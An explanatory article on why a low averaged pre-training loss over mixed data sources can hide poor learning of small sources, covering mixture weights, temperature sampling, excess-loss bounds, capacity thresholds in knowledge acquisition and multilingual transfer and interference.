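# Why a low averaged pre-training loss can hide poor representations of individual data sources

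## The averaged loss and what it says about each source

In self-supervised pre-training, a neural network learns from large amounts of unlabelled data before it is trained for a particular task. The training procedure hides part of a text or recording, the network predicts the missing part from the rest, and an optimiser adjusts the network's parameters to make its predictions slightly better. Most current language models and many speech recognisers start this way.

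Pre-training data rarely come from a single source, meaning a part of the data with its own distinct character. A speech corpus may combine audiobooks with meetings and dictation, and a text corpus may hold program code, encyclopaedia articles and web pages in a hundred languages. Developers usually mix the sources and minimise the loss averaged over the whole mixture. This average can be low even when the model represents one source poorly. *Heterogeneous Self-Supervised Acoustic Pre-Training with Local Constraints* (Cui, Saif and colleagues, 2025) aims to fix this problem for speech recognition.

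### What pre-training produces

The loss measures how bad the predictions are. In next-token prediction, the usual task for language models, the model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. In masked prediction, the model fills in hidden tokens using the words on both sides. *mmBERT* (Marone, Weller and colleagues, 2025) trained a text model for over 1,800 languages this way, masking 30% of the tokens at the start of training and 5% by the end. Speech has no ready-made tokens, so many speech models learn from a contrastive loss, which falls when the model picks the true content of a masked stretch of sound from among false candidates. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), which describes speech recognition for more than 1,600 languages, uses 100 false candidates, all from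 the same recording as the true one.

Developers pre-train a model mainly for its representation, meaning the internal features that it computes from an input and that later tasks build on, rather than for its ability to fill in blanks. For the speech model in *Omnilingual ASR*, the representation is a list of numbers for every 20 milliseconds of sound. Researchers judge a representation mainly in two ways. In probing, they freeze the pre-trained model and train a small model on its features, for example to tell vowels apart. If the small model succeeds, the features contain that information in usable form. In fine-tuning, they continue to train the pre-trained model itself on labelled data for one task. Cui and colleagues, for instance, added a single linear layer with 43 outputs (42 characters and a blank) to their model and trained the combined model on between 40 and 250 hours of transcribed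 speech per task.

Both kinds of test can evaluate one source at a time, which the averaged loss cannot. *What do self-supervised speech models know about Dutch?* (2025) compares what three speech models with the same architecture encode in their features. One was trained on 831 hours of Dutch, another on 960 hours of English audiobooks, and the third on 100,000 hours of European Parliament recordings in 23 languages, including 4,500 hours of Dutch. The third model therefore had more than five times as much Dutch as the first, but Dutch made up only 4.5% of its training mixture. A training curve cannot show whether the amount or the share of Dutch matters more for the representation.

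### How the weights enter

Suppose there are several sources, and write Lᵢ for the per-source loss, the loss on source i alone, measured on data held out from training. The averaged loss is then

L = Σᵢ wᵢ Lᵢ, with every wᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ wᵢ = 1.

The number wᵢ is the mixture weight of source i. In practice, the training program applies the weights by sampling instead of multiplying. It draws each example from source i with probability wᵢ, so the average loss over many examples approaches the value in the formula. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to set these weights, also defines the mixture as a set of sampling probabilities that add up to one.

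Published formulas can make the weights hard to see. The conventional objective in Cui and colleagues weights sources by volume, even though it is written as a sum over M sources divided by M. Each source's term is itself a sum over all its samples, so a source with ten times the data counts ten times as much. Their English pre-training data consist of 1,993 hours from five sources, including 860 hours of audiobooks and 80 hours of meetings. Weighting by volume gives the audiobooks about 0.43 and the meetings about 0.04, while equal weighting would give each source 0.20. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nexus*, also write a plain average over K sources, but they first divide each source's loss by the size of the source and multiply it by a sampling ratio, which sets the source's actual weight.

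Weighting sources by volume, also known as proportional or natural sampling, is a common default in large-scale training, according to the survey. For a fixed training budget, it minimises the maximum number of times any source is repeated. However, *Dolphin-CN-Dialect* (2026), on speech recognition for Chinese dialects, describes how a model under natural sampling learns mostly standard Mandarin and is rarely trained on dialects with little data. Uniform sampling gives every source the same weight, so a very small source is repeated so often that the model starts to memorise it.

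Temperature sampling is the usual compromise. If nᵢ is the size of source i, its sampling probability becomes

pᵢ = nᵢ^(1/τ) / Σⱼ nⱼ^(1/τ),

where τ is the temperature. At τ = 1 this is proportional sampling, and as τ grows the probabilities approach uniform. Take two sources that split the data 90:10. Their sizes stand in the ratio nine to one; at τ = 3.3 the ratio becomes 9^(1/3.3), about 1.95 to one, so the split in training is about 66:34.

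The value in that example is close to what developers have used for well-known multilingual models. The survey lists a temperature of 3.33 for both XLM-R and mT5, and 1.43 for the earlier mBERT. Some papers give the exponent 1/τ instead, so their values can't be compared directly with temperatures. *Omnilingual ASR* uses an exponent of 0.5, or τ = 2, and applies the procedure twice, to the languages within each corpus and then to the corpora. Marone and colleagues lowered the exponent from 0.7 to 0.5 to 0.3 during training, which made their mixture progressively flatter. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026) makes a milder adjustment to a mixture of English and Southeast Asian languages. English would take 94.3% under proportional sampling, and a temperature of 1.21 lowers this to 89.7%, chosen to match the English share in Llama 2.

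Real imbalances are far larger than nine to one. *UniMax* (Chung, Constant and colleagues, 2023) reports that mC4, a web corpus of about a hundred languages, has over 92,000 times as many characters of English as of Yoruba. Raising that ratio to the power 1/3.33 reduces it to about 31 to one, but the smallest languages are then repeated more than 100 times in a training budget of a trillion tokens.

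A weight only has meaning together with its unit. In the training data for *TokEval* (2026), a suite for testing tokenisers, a program drew whole documents, choosing each language with a probability proportional to its estimated number of characters in a large web corpus. This gave languages with long documents a larger share of the text. Russian rose from 32.9% of the bytes of the 30 languages in the original corpus to 54.2% in the resulting mixture, while Chinese fell from 11.8% to 3.9%, although nobody had decided that Russian should count for more. The actual wᵢ in a training run is the source's share of the tokens or bytes on which the loss was computed, which the configuration file may not show.

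### An average that improves while a source gets worse

Training on a mixture of three sources with weights 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 might produce either of two models, A and B.

| Source | Weight | Loss, model A | Share of the average | Loss, model B | Share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.90 | 2.00 | 1.800 | 1.95 | 1.755 |
| Medium | 0.08 | 2.50 | 0.200 | 2.50 | 0.200 |
| Small | 0.02 | 3.00 | 0.060 | 4.50 | 0.090 |
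| Averaged loss | | | 2.060 | | 2.045 |

Model B has the lower average loss, so it is the better model by the training objective, but its loss on the small source is 1.5 higher than model A's. If the losses are in nats per token (a nat is the unit of a natural logarithm), exponentiating a loss gives the number of equally likely tokens that would produce the same uncertainty. On the small source, this number is 20 for model A and 90 for model B. On the large source, it is 7.4 for model A and 7.0 for model B, an improvement that few users would notice.

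The large source has 0.90/0.02 = 45 times the weight of the small one, so each drop of 0.01 in its loss can offset a rise of up to 0.45 in the small source's loss. The drop of 0.05 in the table could offset a rise of up to 2.25. The small source's loss rose by only 1.5, so the two changes together lower the averaged loss.

A small change in the weights can reverse the preference. Model B has the lower average loss as long as the large source's weight is more than 30 times the small source's, since 1.5/0.05 = 30. If the weights in the table are proportional to data size, any temperature above about 1.12 pushes the ratio below 30 and gives model A the lower average. Even the mild temperature of 1.21 in *Equity with Efficiency* would be enough. This calculation holds the two models fixed, but in real training, changing the weights also changes the resulting models.

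### The guarantee that remains

The average does rule some things out, which are easier to see if we split each source's loss, Lᵢ, into a part that training can remove and a part that it cannot. Text and speech are partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would be unsure of the next word. A perfect model's loss on source i is that source's irreducible loss, Hᵢ. The rest is the excess loss, eᵢ = Lᵢ − Hᵢ.

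The distinction became common in this field with *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020), which fitted the losses of increasingly large models with a constant plus a term that shrinks as a power of model size or compute. The paper interprets the constant as an estimate of the data's entropy, the average unpredictability of the source itself. The shrinking term estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. For the usual prediction losses, the loss is exactly the sum of the entropy and the divergence (*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, 2026), and the divergence is never negative, so eᵢ ≥ 0 for every source. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) states that, for each context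 length, the loss cannot fall below the entropy of the next token given the preceding ones, and that it reaches this floor only with unlimited data and a model of sufficient capacity. A longer context lowers the floor, so a source's irreducible loss depends on the context length.

The guarantee follows in two lines. Let ē = Σᵢ wᵢ eᵢ be the average excess. None of the terms in this sum is negative, so no single term can be larger than the sum:

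wᵢ eᵢ ≤ ē, and therefore eᵢ ≤ ē / wᵢ.

An average excess of 0.05 thus limits the excess on a source with weight 0.90 to 0.056, which is a useful limit. With weight 0.08 the limit is 0.625, and with weight 0.02 it is 2.5. For Yoruba under proportional sampling of mC4, where its weight would be less than 1/92,000, the limit is above 4,600 nats per token. The average therefore guarantees nothing about Yoruba, since even a model that guessed uniformly at random among 250,000 tokens would have a loss of only 12.4.

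The worst case requires every other source to be exactly at its irreducible loss, so it should be rare. The table shows a milder version. If the irreducible losses of the large, medium and small sources are 1.90, 2.40 and 2.90, Model A has an excess loss of 0.10 on every source. Model B has excess losses of 0.05, 0.10 and 1.60, with an average of 0.085. Model B's average is still lower than Model A's after subtracting the irreducible losses, so the subtraction does not reveal the damage on the small source. The small source's excess of 1.60 is also well below its limit of 4.25.

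Using this bound requires knowing the floor, and nobody knows it for real data. Henighan and colleagues could not get a meaningful estimate for natural language from the largest models of 2020. Current estimates are extrapolations. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses a floor of 0.593 bits per byte for its test text, while the best loss among its reference models is 0.638. The estimate also depends on which curve is fitted. For program code, *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) reports that one standard formula puts the floor well above zero and another puts it close to zero, when both are fitted to the same training runs.

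Researchers therefore often subtract the loss of a reference model instead. That is practical, but it weakens the guarantee, because a good model can beat the reference and its excess is then negative. Suppose that the model beats the reference by 0.05 on everything except a source of weight 0.02. An average excess of 0.05 now leaves room for an excess of (0.05 + 0.98 × 0.05)/0.02 = 4.95 on that source, nearly twice the earlier limit. Gains elsewhere can cover for the loss, just as in the table. (Why per-source losses are hard to compare with each other at all is a separate difficulty.)

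A version of the bound holds even when nobody has labelled the sources. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, consider every subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the data and derive a formula for the worst average loss among them. If losses cannot be negative, their formula implies that this worst loss is at most the overall average divided by α. They observe that minimising the average does not ensure a uniformly low loss across subpopulations, and the bound is weaker for smaller ones. Because a subpopulation can be a group within a single source, a developer who has listed the sources carefully may still miss one that the model serves badly.

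Minimising the average also ensures that no source's loss can be lowered without raising another's. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) proves this in a lemma. If training finds the model with the lowest possible average, and every source has some weight, then any model with different per-source losses must be worse on at least one source. Otherwise, that model would be at least as good on every source and better on one, so its average would be lower than the minimum, which is impossible. However, the lemma doesn't determine which sources do worse. Models A and B pass the same test against each other, since each is better than the other on some source, but most people would not call them equally fair to the small source.

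### Why an unlimited model would have nothing to hide

If the average excess is zero, the bound implies that every per-source excess is also zero. A model that was optimal for every source at once would serve no source badly, whatever the weights. Chen and colleagues ask whether real training ends at a point that minimises the loss of every source or at one that only minimises the sum.

Sources conflict very little just because a single model has to serve them all without knowing in advance which one a document belongs to. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (Koolen and de Rooij, 2013) gives the standard argument for a predictor that combines several experts, each with a prior weight. The combined predictor gives any sequence at least w times the probability that the best expert gives it, where w is that expert's weight, so its total loss is at most −ln w higher. If each expert is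 a perfect model of one source, sharing adds at most 3.9 nats per document for a source of weight 0.02, or about 0.004 nats per token over a thousand-token document. The combined predictor identifies the source from the first few words and then predicts almost as well as that source's expert.

For a source to do badly under a low average, something has to be in short supply. It may be capacity, the amount of information about the data that the model can store. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) gives an upper bound of bN bits for a model with N parameters of b bits each. A model at that limit has to leave something out, and omitting the small source raises the averaged loss least. The shortage may also be in the data. A model trained on the same few Yoruba pages a hundred times can lower its training loss by memorising them, without getting better at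 Yoruba. Or the optimisation may stop too soon. The small source contributes only 2% of the objective in the example, so it has a correspondingly small effect on each parameter update, and the training budget may run out before the model has learned it.

Chung and colleagues found a similar pattern in real languages when they tracked held-out loss separately for English and Yoruba in models of three sizes. At a low sampling temperature, the loss was much lower for English than for Yoruba, and increasing model size alone did little to close the gap. Some of the gap could be irreducible if Yoruba text in this corpus is harder to predict. But the gap closed when they sampled the languages more evenly and limited how often text was repeated, which suggests that much of it was excess loss that better training could remove. This comparison is imperfect because they built a separate vocabulary for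 each way of sampling, and loss per token depends on the vocabulary. With a high temperature and no limit on repeats, the largest model clearly overfitted on Yoruba while the smallest showed no obvious sign of it, so added capacity can also lead to overfitting when data are scarce.

### When the average is the right target

A developer could reasonably want to minimize the average. If wᵢ is the share of future use that will fall on source i, then L is the expected loss per token of use, and model B in the table is the better product. One may still dislike the trade-off, since a rise of 1.5 could make the model useless for a few people, while most would barely notice a drop of 0.05. But a developer who set the weights with use in mind has at least made that trade-off knowingly.

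The weights seldom come from such a decision. Under proportional sampling, they reflect how much text or audio somebody managed to collect, which depends more on web publishing habits than on need. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) compares each language's share of pages in Common Crawl, the web archive behind many training corpora, with its share of the world's speakers. English has 42.1% of the pages and 18.5% of the speakers, while Arabic has 0.7% and 4.1%. Chinese and Japanese each have 5.6% of the pages, although Chinese has more than nine times as many speakers. *Structural Silence* (2026) reports 67 English training tokens for every Bengali token, although the two languages have broadly similar numbers of native speakers. *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), a review of the causes of such gaps, likewise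 concludes that the composition of web data in general correlates poorly with where people live.

Speaker counts would not make ideal weights either, because many people use a second language online and training on one language can help with another. The same review argues that balance has to account for how much information each token carries, which differs between languages. Temperature sampling deliberately departs from raw availability, but its weights are still a function of the same counts nᵢ. It shrinks the differences in volume but keeps the languages in the same order, so a language with little text still ranks below one with more text, even if it has more speakers.

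Volume is also a poor guide to what a source contains. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a web corpus covering 1,868 combinations of language and script. In 1,320 of them, about 70%, more than half of the documents come from Bible or Wikipedia sites, mostly Bible sites. If a developer raises the weight of such a language, the model makes more passes over scripture. If the held-out text comes from the same collection, a low loss on it shows mainly that the model predicts scripture well.

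## How limited capacity can leave a small source unlearned

When capacity is limited, the mixture weights determine what a model learns at all. Gu, Lyu and colleagues study this case in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, using a mixture of ordinary web text and a source dense with facts. Models below a certain size learn almost none of the facts, while somewhat larger ones learn most of them. A similar jump occurs at a fixed model size when the fact-dense source's mixture weight, which they call the mixing ratio r, passes a threshold.

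### Capacity goes where it lowers the average most

Gu and colleagues compare training to the knapsack problem, in which someone must fill a bag of limited size with the most valuable set of items. The bag is the model's capacity, and each item is a piece of information. An item's size is the number of bits needed to store it, and its value is how much it lowers the averaged loss. The best packing starts with the items that have the most value per bit.

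As a model uses its capacity to learn web text, the first things it learns, such as common words and grammar, lower the loss a great deal, and later ones lower it less and less. But if the model is learning facts about unrelated people, and they all come up equally often, the thousandth fact lowers the loss as much as the first.

Suppose that capacity comes in equal blocks. Successive blocks spent on web text lower the web loss by 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, while every block spent on facts lowers the loss on the facts by 1.00. Multiplying by the mixture weights gives the effect on the averaged loss:

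| Block | Web text, r = 0.10 | Facts, r = 0.10 | Web text, r = 0.05 | Facts, r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.360 | 0.100 | 0.380 | 0.050 |
| Second | 0.180 | 0.100 | 0.190 | 0.050 |
| Third | 0.090 | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.050 |
| Fourth | 0.045 | 0.100 | 0.048 | 0.050 |

At r = 0.10, a model with two blocks uses both for web text and predicts the facts no better than if it had never seen them. A larger model uses its third and later blocks for the facts until it has stored them all. At r = 0.05, the third block is also used for web text, so a model needs four blocks to learn any facts. In both cases, the model that learns none of the facts still has the lowest averaged loss possible for its size.

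### The threshold as a formula

The theory replaces the training procedure with an ideal learner. The facts to be learned are drawn at random before training, such as an invented person's birthplace from a list of cities. A learner sees the data and produces a model that can carry at most M bits of information about those draws. The optimal bounded-capacity learner is the one with the lowest expected loss within that limit. Its definition doesn't depend on gradient descent or network architecture, so it describes the best that any training method could do within that limit.

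For facts alone, the result is a straight line. Let each fact come up p times per token of the source, let H be the number of bits needed to describe all the facts together, and measure the loss in bits. The lowest achievable loss with capacity M is then

F(M) = C + p · max(H − M, 0),

where C is the loss that remains once the model knows every fact. Each stored bit saves one bit of loss whenever its fact comes up, so the loss falls with slope p until the model has stored all H bits. After that, more capacity does not help.

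Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) had already found a similar linear pattern in experiments on facts alone. In *Physics of Language Models*, they trained language models on synthetic biographies and estimated how many bits of knowledge each model held. GPT-2-style models stored about 2 bits per parameter across a wide range of sizes if each fact appeared 1,000 times in training. With 100 exposures, the figure fell to about 1 bit. One person's details take about 48 bits, based on the numbers of possible birth dates, cities, universities, majors and employers in the data. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 70 million parameters would have room for nearly 3 million people if it had nothing else to learn, so a small source can be absent from a model that could easily hold it.

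In a mixture, the learner has to split its capacity. Write G(m) for the lowest achievable loss on web text with m bits, and suppose that web text and facts have no information in common. If the facts receive k bits, the averaged loss is

r · F(k) + (1 − r) · G(M − k).

One more bit for the facts lowers this average by rp, and one more bit for web text lowers it by (1 − r) times the slope of G at that point, written |G′|. The facts receive nothing as long as the web bit is worth more. The critical capacity M\* is the point where the two are equal:

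|G′(M\*)| = rp / (1 − r).

By the theorem for mixtures, the optimal learner's loss on the facts is the same as with no capacity until capacity reaches M\*, and it is as low as with unlimited capacity once capacity exceeds M\* + H.

To predict how M\* grows, Gu and colleagues assume that web loss follows a power law, G(m) = C′ + A·m^(−α), as losses in scaling studies roughly do. The slope is then αA·m^(−(α+1)), and solving for the critical capacity gives

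M\* = (αA(1 − r) / (rp))^(1/(α+1)).

For a small r, the critical size is proportional to (1/(rp))^(1/(α+1)). With α = 0.283, the exponent 1/(α+1) is about 0.78, so halving a small r raises the critical size by a factor of 2^0.78, or about 1.7. Dividing r by ten raises it about sixfold. For larger ratios the factor 1 − r also matters, so going from r = 0.2 to r = 0.1 raises the critical size by a factor of about 1.9.

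For a model of fixed size, the same formula gives a threshold for the product rp, the number of times each fact appears per token of the whole mixture. This threshold frequency falls as M^(−(α+1)), so doubling the model's size should lower it by a factor of about 2.4.

The transition is sharp when the facts take up only a small share of the model's capacity. If storing all of them would take 10% of the capacity, the model goes from storing none of them to storing all of them while r/(1 − r) rises by about 14%. With a threshold at r = 0.25, the model has learned all of them by r = 0.28.

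The loss on the facts only begins to fall at the critical size, but a plot of averaged loss against model size has no jump or corner there. At that size, an extra bit of capacity lowers the average by the same amount whether the model uses it for the facts or for the rest of the data, so the average falls at the same rate just before and just after.

### Invented biographies in real web text

To test the theory, Gu and colleagues generated biographies of invented people and mixed them with FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of educational web pages. They trained models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using the architecture of the Pythia language models. An invented person's birthday appears only in the biographies, so a model's accuracy on such facts measures what it learned from that source alone.

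The 70M model's accuracy on the biographies stayed near zero at every mixing ratio (r) up to 0.25, where biographies made up a quarter of its training text. The 410M model's accuracy stayed near zero up to r = 0.3 and reached 80% at r = 0.4.

The larger model may have needed the larger ratio because its source contained more biographies. In the theory, the threshold is a certain frequency per fact, and each biography appears less often at the same r when the source contains more of them. The two ratios can therefore be used to compare model sizes only if the number of biographies is equal.

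At r = 0.2, the 70M model still failed to learn the biographies after longer training, in which it saw each one about 3,000 times. That is three times the exposure that was enough for full storage in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments on facts alone. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that the model had seen the facts too few times. The model may still not have reached the optimum described by the theory, because training could have settled into a state from which the facts were hard to learn.

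Allen-Zhu and Li got a different result when they mixed their biographies with "junk" data. With one useful token for every seven junk tokens (r = 0.125), the capacity for useful knowledge fell by a factor of 20 when the model saw each useful fact 100 times. More exposures restored most of that capacity, and after 1,000 it was only 1.3 times lower than after 100 exposures without junk. The formula suggests that the results may differ because data with little worth storing take up capacity only briefly, whereas web text always contains some further pattern that would lower the loss.

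The predicted power law also held approximately. The threshold frequency should fall with model size with an exponent of 1.283, and Gu and colleagues measured 1.152. The difference of about 10% matters for long extrapolations. If model size increased a hundredfold, the threshold would fall by a factor of about 370 under the predicted exponent and about 200 under the measured one.

Other work also finds frequency thresholds, but with less control over the cause. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026), a theoretical paper on why models invent facts, discusses an experiment with 400,000 synthetic profiles. A model of about 253 million parameters reached only about 40% accuracy on people who appeared four times in training. With so few exposures, the model might have failed even if it had plenty of free capacity.

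*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tests models on real facts, with questions sorted into seven tiers partly by how many web documents mention the subject. Larger models know rarer facts, as a threshold frequency would predict. Within each tier, however, accuracy follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of model size, so the boundary between known and unknown facts is more gradual than in the theory. The models also differ in their training data, so this is weaker evidence about capacity than an experiment with a controlled mixture would give.

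### Why discarding data can help

If the model is below the threshold, a developer can raise r, but the model then trains on less web text. Gu and colleagues propose two remedies that instead raise p, the frequency of each fact.

Random subsampling removes part of the fact source while keeping its mixing ratio the same. If a developer deletes half of a million biographies, each of the remaining 500,000 appears twice as often. The critical model size falls by a factor of about 1.7, and the remaining facts also take up less capacity. A model that would have learned almost none of the original biographies may now learn most of those that remain.

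The same deletion is harmful if the model was already above the threshold, because the model could have learned the deleted facts. Subsampling is therefore useful only to a developer who knows roughly which side of the threshold the model is on. The developer can find this out by testing the model on the facts, but not from the averaged loss.

Compact knowledge mixing keeps the facts but shortens their wording. For example, a sentence about where someone grew up can become a name followed by a city. The same number of tokens can then repeat each fact more often, so p rises without an increase in r. If the short form takes a quarter of the tokens, each fact can appear four times as often, and the critical size falls to about a third of its previous value. This works best for knowledge that can be reduced to names and values. Shortening conversations or text in a regional dialect this way would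 remove much of what a developer wants the model to learn.

Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026), in *Cram Less to Fit More*, provide independent support for discarding data. They select training examples by training loss alone, aiming to reduce the number of facts and make their frequencies more equal. On a Wikipedia corpus with labelled facts, this let a 110-million-parameter model memorise 1.3 times as many facts about entities as it did with standard training, matching a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the full corpus. The gain is smaller than going from learning none of the facts to learning most of them, as one would expect when some facts are already common enough to learn.

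### Shared information and imperfect learners

The theorem for mixtures assumes that the facts and the web text carry no information about each other. This is nearly true of invented birthdays. But real sources share vocabulary, grammar and subject matter, so what a model learns from the large source may also help it learn the small one.

Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, make a weaker assumption. In their account, sources share a head of common skills, such as grammar and basic arithmetic, and each has its own tail of rare skills. Only the tails compete for capacity. If a source has too small a weight, the model doesn't learn that source's tail but still learns the skills it shares with the others, so less is lost than with the biographies.

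A test of this account used 64 models with a billion parameters each, all trained on different mixtures of 17 sources. A formula based only on capacity competition predicted the per-source losses for unseen mixtures with a mean error of 2.06%. The best existing formula had an error of 2.21% but needed 595 fitted parameters, compared with 51. The difference in error is small, so the main support for the capacity account is that it fits as well with far fewer parameters. The error also stayed low in a simulation where up to 40% of the supposedly separate skills were shared, although the simulation doesn't measure how much real sources overlap.

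Even where sources do overlap, a model may fail to use it. In *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026), small models trained on the same kind of text in several different presentations, with some translations between them. The models quickly learned to translate. In most settings, however, the translations hardly lowered the final loss, and the presentations continued to compete for capacity. With eight presentations, under some conditions, the translations did help the model to unify them. An optimal learner would store shared content once. (Whether real languages share it is the central question about multilingual models.)

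The same paper suggests that capacity goes to the data with the most recognisable structure, and disputes that frequency or relative loss alone determines where it goes. If so, a model could learn a small source with a regular format better than the formula predicts, and a larger but irregular source worse.

Two other results suggest that actual training falls short of the optimum. Ye and colleagues find that accuracy stays below the capacity limit whenever the facts contain more information than the model can hold, and that skewed frequencies widen the gap. An optimal learner would fill its capacity with the most common facts and ignore the rest. Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token in front of every useful passage, which reduced the loss of capacity from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The token changes neither the share of useful data nor the frequency of the facts, so the knapsack account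 does not predict such a large improvement. Much of the lost capacity must have been due to the way the model learned, at least at 100 exposures per fact.

How well a model learns a source depends on the amount of data it has seen from that source as well as on the model's capacity. Dai and Zheng point out that if capacity were the only limit, the best training weights would always equal the weights the developer uses to evaluate the model, which contradicts experience. They therefore add a term for the amount of data seen from each source, which reduces the prediction error from 2.06% to 1.53% and shifts the best weights towards sources that are harder to learn.

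### Sources that contain more than equal facts

The sharp threshold depends most on the third idealisation, that all facts are equally frequent and equally long. In a real source, some facts come up constantly and others only once. Each may have its own threshold, but as a model grows it will cross them one after another, so its loss on the whole source will fall gradually. Gu and colleagues concede that the sharp transition they observe in uniform data need not appear in a heterogeneous source.

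Dai and Zheng's formula gives an idea of how a heterogeneous source fares. When the sources are equally difficult and the model is large, each source receives capacity in proportion to its weight raised to the power 1/(b + 1), where b describes how quickly the loss falls with capacity. With the earlier weights of 0.90 and 0.02 and a b of 0.283, the large source gets about 19 times as much capacity as the small one, and the small source's excess loss is about 2.3 times that of the large one. The model still learns something from the small source.

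Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, extend the capacity account to real data. They trained a small, a medium and a large model on the same mixture of mathematics and general knowledge. The improvement from small to large was about 2.4 times the improvement from small to medium for mathematics, and about 4.3 times for knowledge. The step from medium to large therefore accounted for a larger share of the gain in knowledge than in mathematics.

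They conclude that a growing model does not divide its additional capacity in fixed proportions. This is plausible, but another possible explanation is that the loss on knowledge falls at a different rate as capacity grows. If both sources had the same exponent, each would get a fixed share of capacity at every model size under their own optimisation problem. The measurements show that the two sources respond differently to scale, but not how much capacity either one occupies.

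### Small models as guides to large ones

Developers often choose mixture weights with a proxy model, a small model that stands in for the large one they intend to train. This is risky because raising r from zero to just under the proxy's threshold lowers its web performance without improving its performance on the facts. A search based on the proxy will then lead them to either drop the source or give it a very large weight.

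The large model might need neither. If a 70M proxy has its threshold a little above r = 0.25, the measured exponent would put the threshold at about 0.2% for a model a hundred times larger trained on the same facts. The extrapolation is long and the exact figure is uncertain, but applying the proxy's threshold to the large model would be a very large error.

For heterogeneous sources, the shift is smaller and developers can partly correct for it. Dai and Zheng fitted their formula to models of 200 million parameters and used it to calculate a mixture for a model of 700 million parameters trained on twice as much data. On the larger model, this mixture gave a lower test loss than the mixture calculated for the smaller size. Li and colleagues fitted their law to models of up to 7 billion parameters and applied it to one of 55 billion. These models use only some of their parameters for each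 token, up to 150 million in the smaller models and 1.2 billion in the large one. The resulting mixture improved benchmark performance by up to 3% over earlier methods, and finding it took half the resources.

Both corrections rely on losses that already change smoothly at small model sizes. A source of rare, equally frequent facts is harder to handle, because every proxy model below the threshold has the same poor loss on it. A curve fitted to those losses cannot predict the size at which the loss will start to fall.

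## How languages help and hinder each other in one model

Languages such as Spanish and Portuguese overlap far more than invented biographies and web text do, so training on one language can lower the loss on the other. Researchers call this transfer, and they call it interference when training on one language raises the loss on another. Both can happen in the same training run, and a per-source loss reflects only their net effect.

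In 2020, Conneau and colleagues, who built the hundred-language model XLM-R, described how this balance changes as a model of fixed capacity learns more languages. At first, adding languages improves performance, especially on languages with little text. Past a certain number, performance declines, both within single languages and when the model applies what it learned in one language to another. This pattern became known as the curse of multilinguality.

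### Data, capacity and conflicting gradients

Adding languages to a training run changes several things at once, and people often call all of them the "curse". If the total number of training tokens stays the same, every language gets fewer tokens, which would hurt even a model of unlimited size. The same number of parameters also has to store more words, grammar and facts, which is the shortage of capacity that the knapsack account describes. And the languages may push the parameters in conflicting directions during training, even if one setting would suit all of them.

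The gradient of a loss is the direction in which a change of the parameters raises it fastest, so the optimiser moves the parameters the opposite way. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of the losses on two languages, and w₁ and w₂ their mixture weights. A small step of size η on the averaged loss changes the loss on language 1 by about

ΔL₁ ≈ −η (w₁ |g₁|² + w₂ g₁·g₂).

If the two gradients point in similar directions, g₁·g₂ is positive and language 2 speeds up learning of language 1. If they point in opposing directions, g₁·g₂ is negative and the step can raise the loss on language 1. When the gradients have equal length and the languages have equal weights, the loss on language 1 can't rise, because the two effects at worst cancel out. But if language 1 has a weight of 0.02 and language 2 has 0.98, even a very slight conflict raises the loss on language 1, since the cosine of the angle between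 the gradients only has to fall below about −0.02.

The distinction matters because a shortage of data calls for more text, a shortage of capacity for a larger model, and a conflict between gradients for a different way of combining them. An experiment can rule out a shortage of data by keeping the number of tokens per language fixed. Capacity and conflict are harder to separate because a larger model has more capacity but may also have less conflict, since it has more parameters and the languages need not share the same ones. The large recent studies measure losses and task scores rather than gradients, so they mostly show the combined effect of capacity and conflict.

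### What one language's text is worth to another

The most extensive measurements come from *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025), which reports 774 training experiments with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters on a web corpus of more than 400 languages. It evaluates 48 of these languages with a loss meant to be comparable across vocabularies.

To measure transfer from a partner language p to a target language t, they trained a model with 2 billion parameters on the target language alone for d = 42 billion tokens and recorded its loss. They trained a second model of the same size on equal parts of both languages and found the number of tokens, σ, that it needed to reach the same loss on the target language. The bilingual transfer score is

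BTS(p→t) = −(σ − 2d)/d = 2 − σ/d.

Half of the bilingual model's tokens are in the target language. If it needs 84 billion tokens, it has trained on as much target-language text as the first model, and the score is zero because the partner language neither helped nor hindered. A bilingual model that needs only 75.6 billion tokens scores +0.2, and one that needs 92.4 billion scores −0.2. Because the score compares only amounts of target-language text, it doesn't account for the part of the training budget used on the partner language. A developer with 84 billion tokens of the target language would usually do better to train on those alone, even if the transfer score were zero.

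Longpre and colleagues measured only about 80 scores in this way, all among ten widely used languages such as English, Chinese and Hindi. They filled in the rest of a 38-by-38 language table with a procedure that needed less computation. They took a model already trained on all the languages of the corpus, continued its training on one language at a time, and recorded how the losses on the others changed. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, then estimated the transfer scores from these changes. In cross-validation, it explained 85% of the variation in the measured scores. That is a good fit, but the test pairs came from the same ten languages, so it doesn't establish how accurate the estimates are for Urdu or Pashto, which the table shows suffering interference from every other language.

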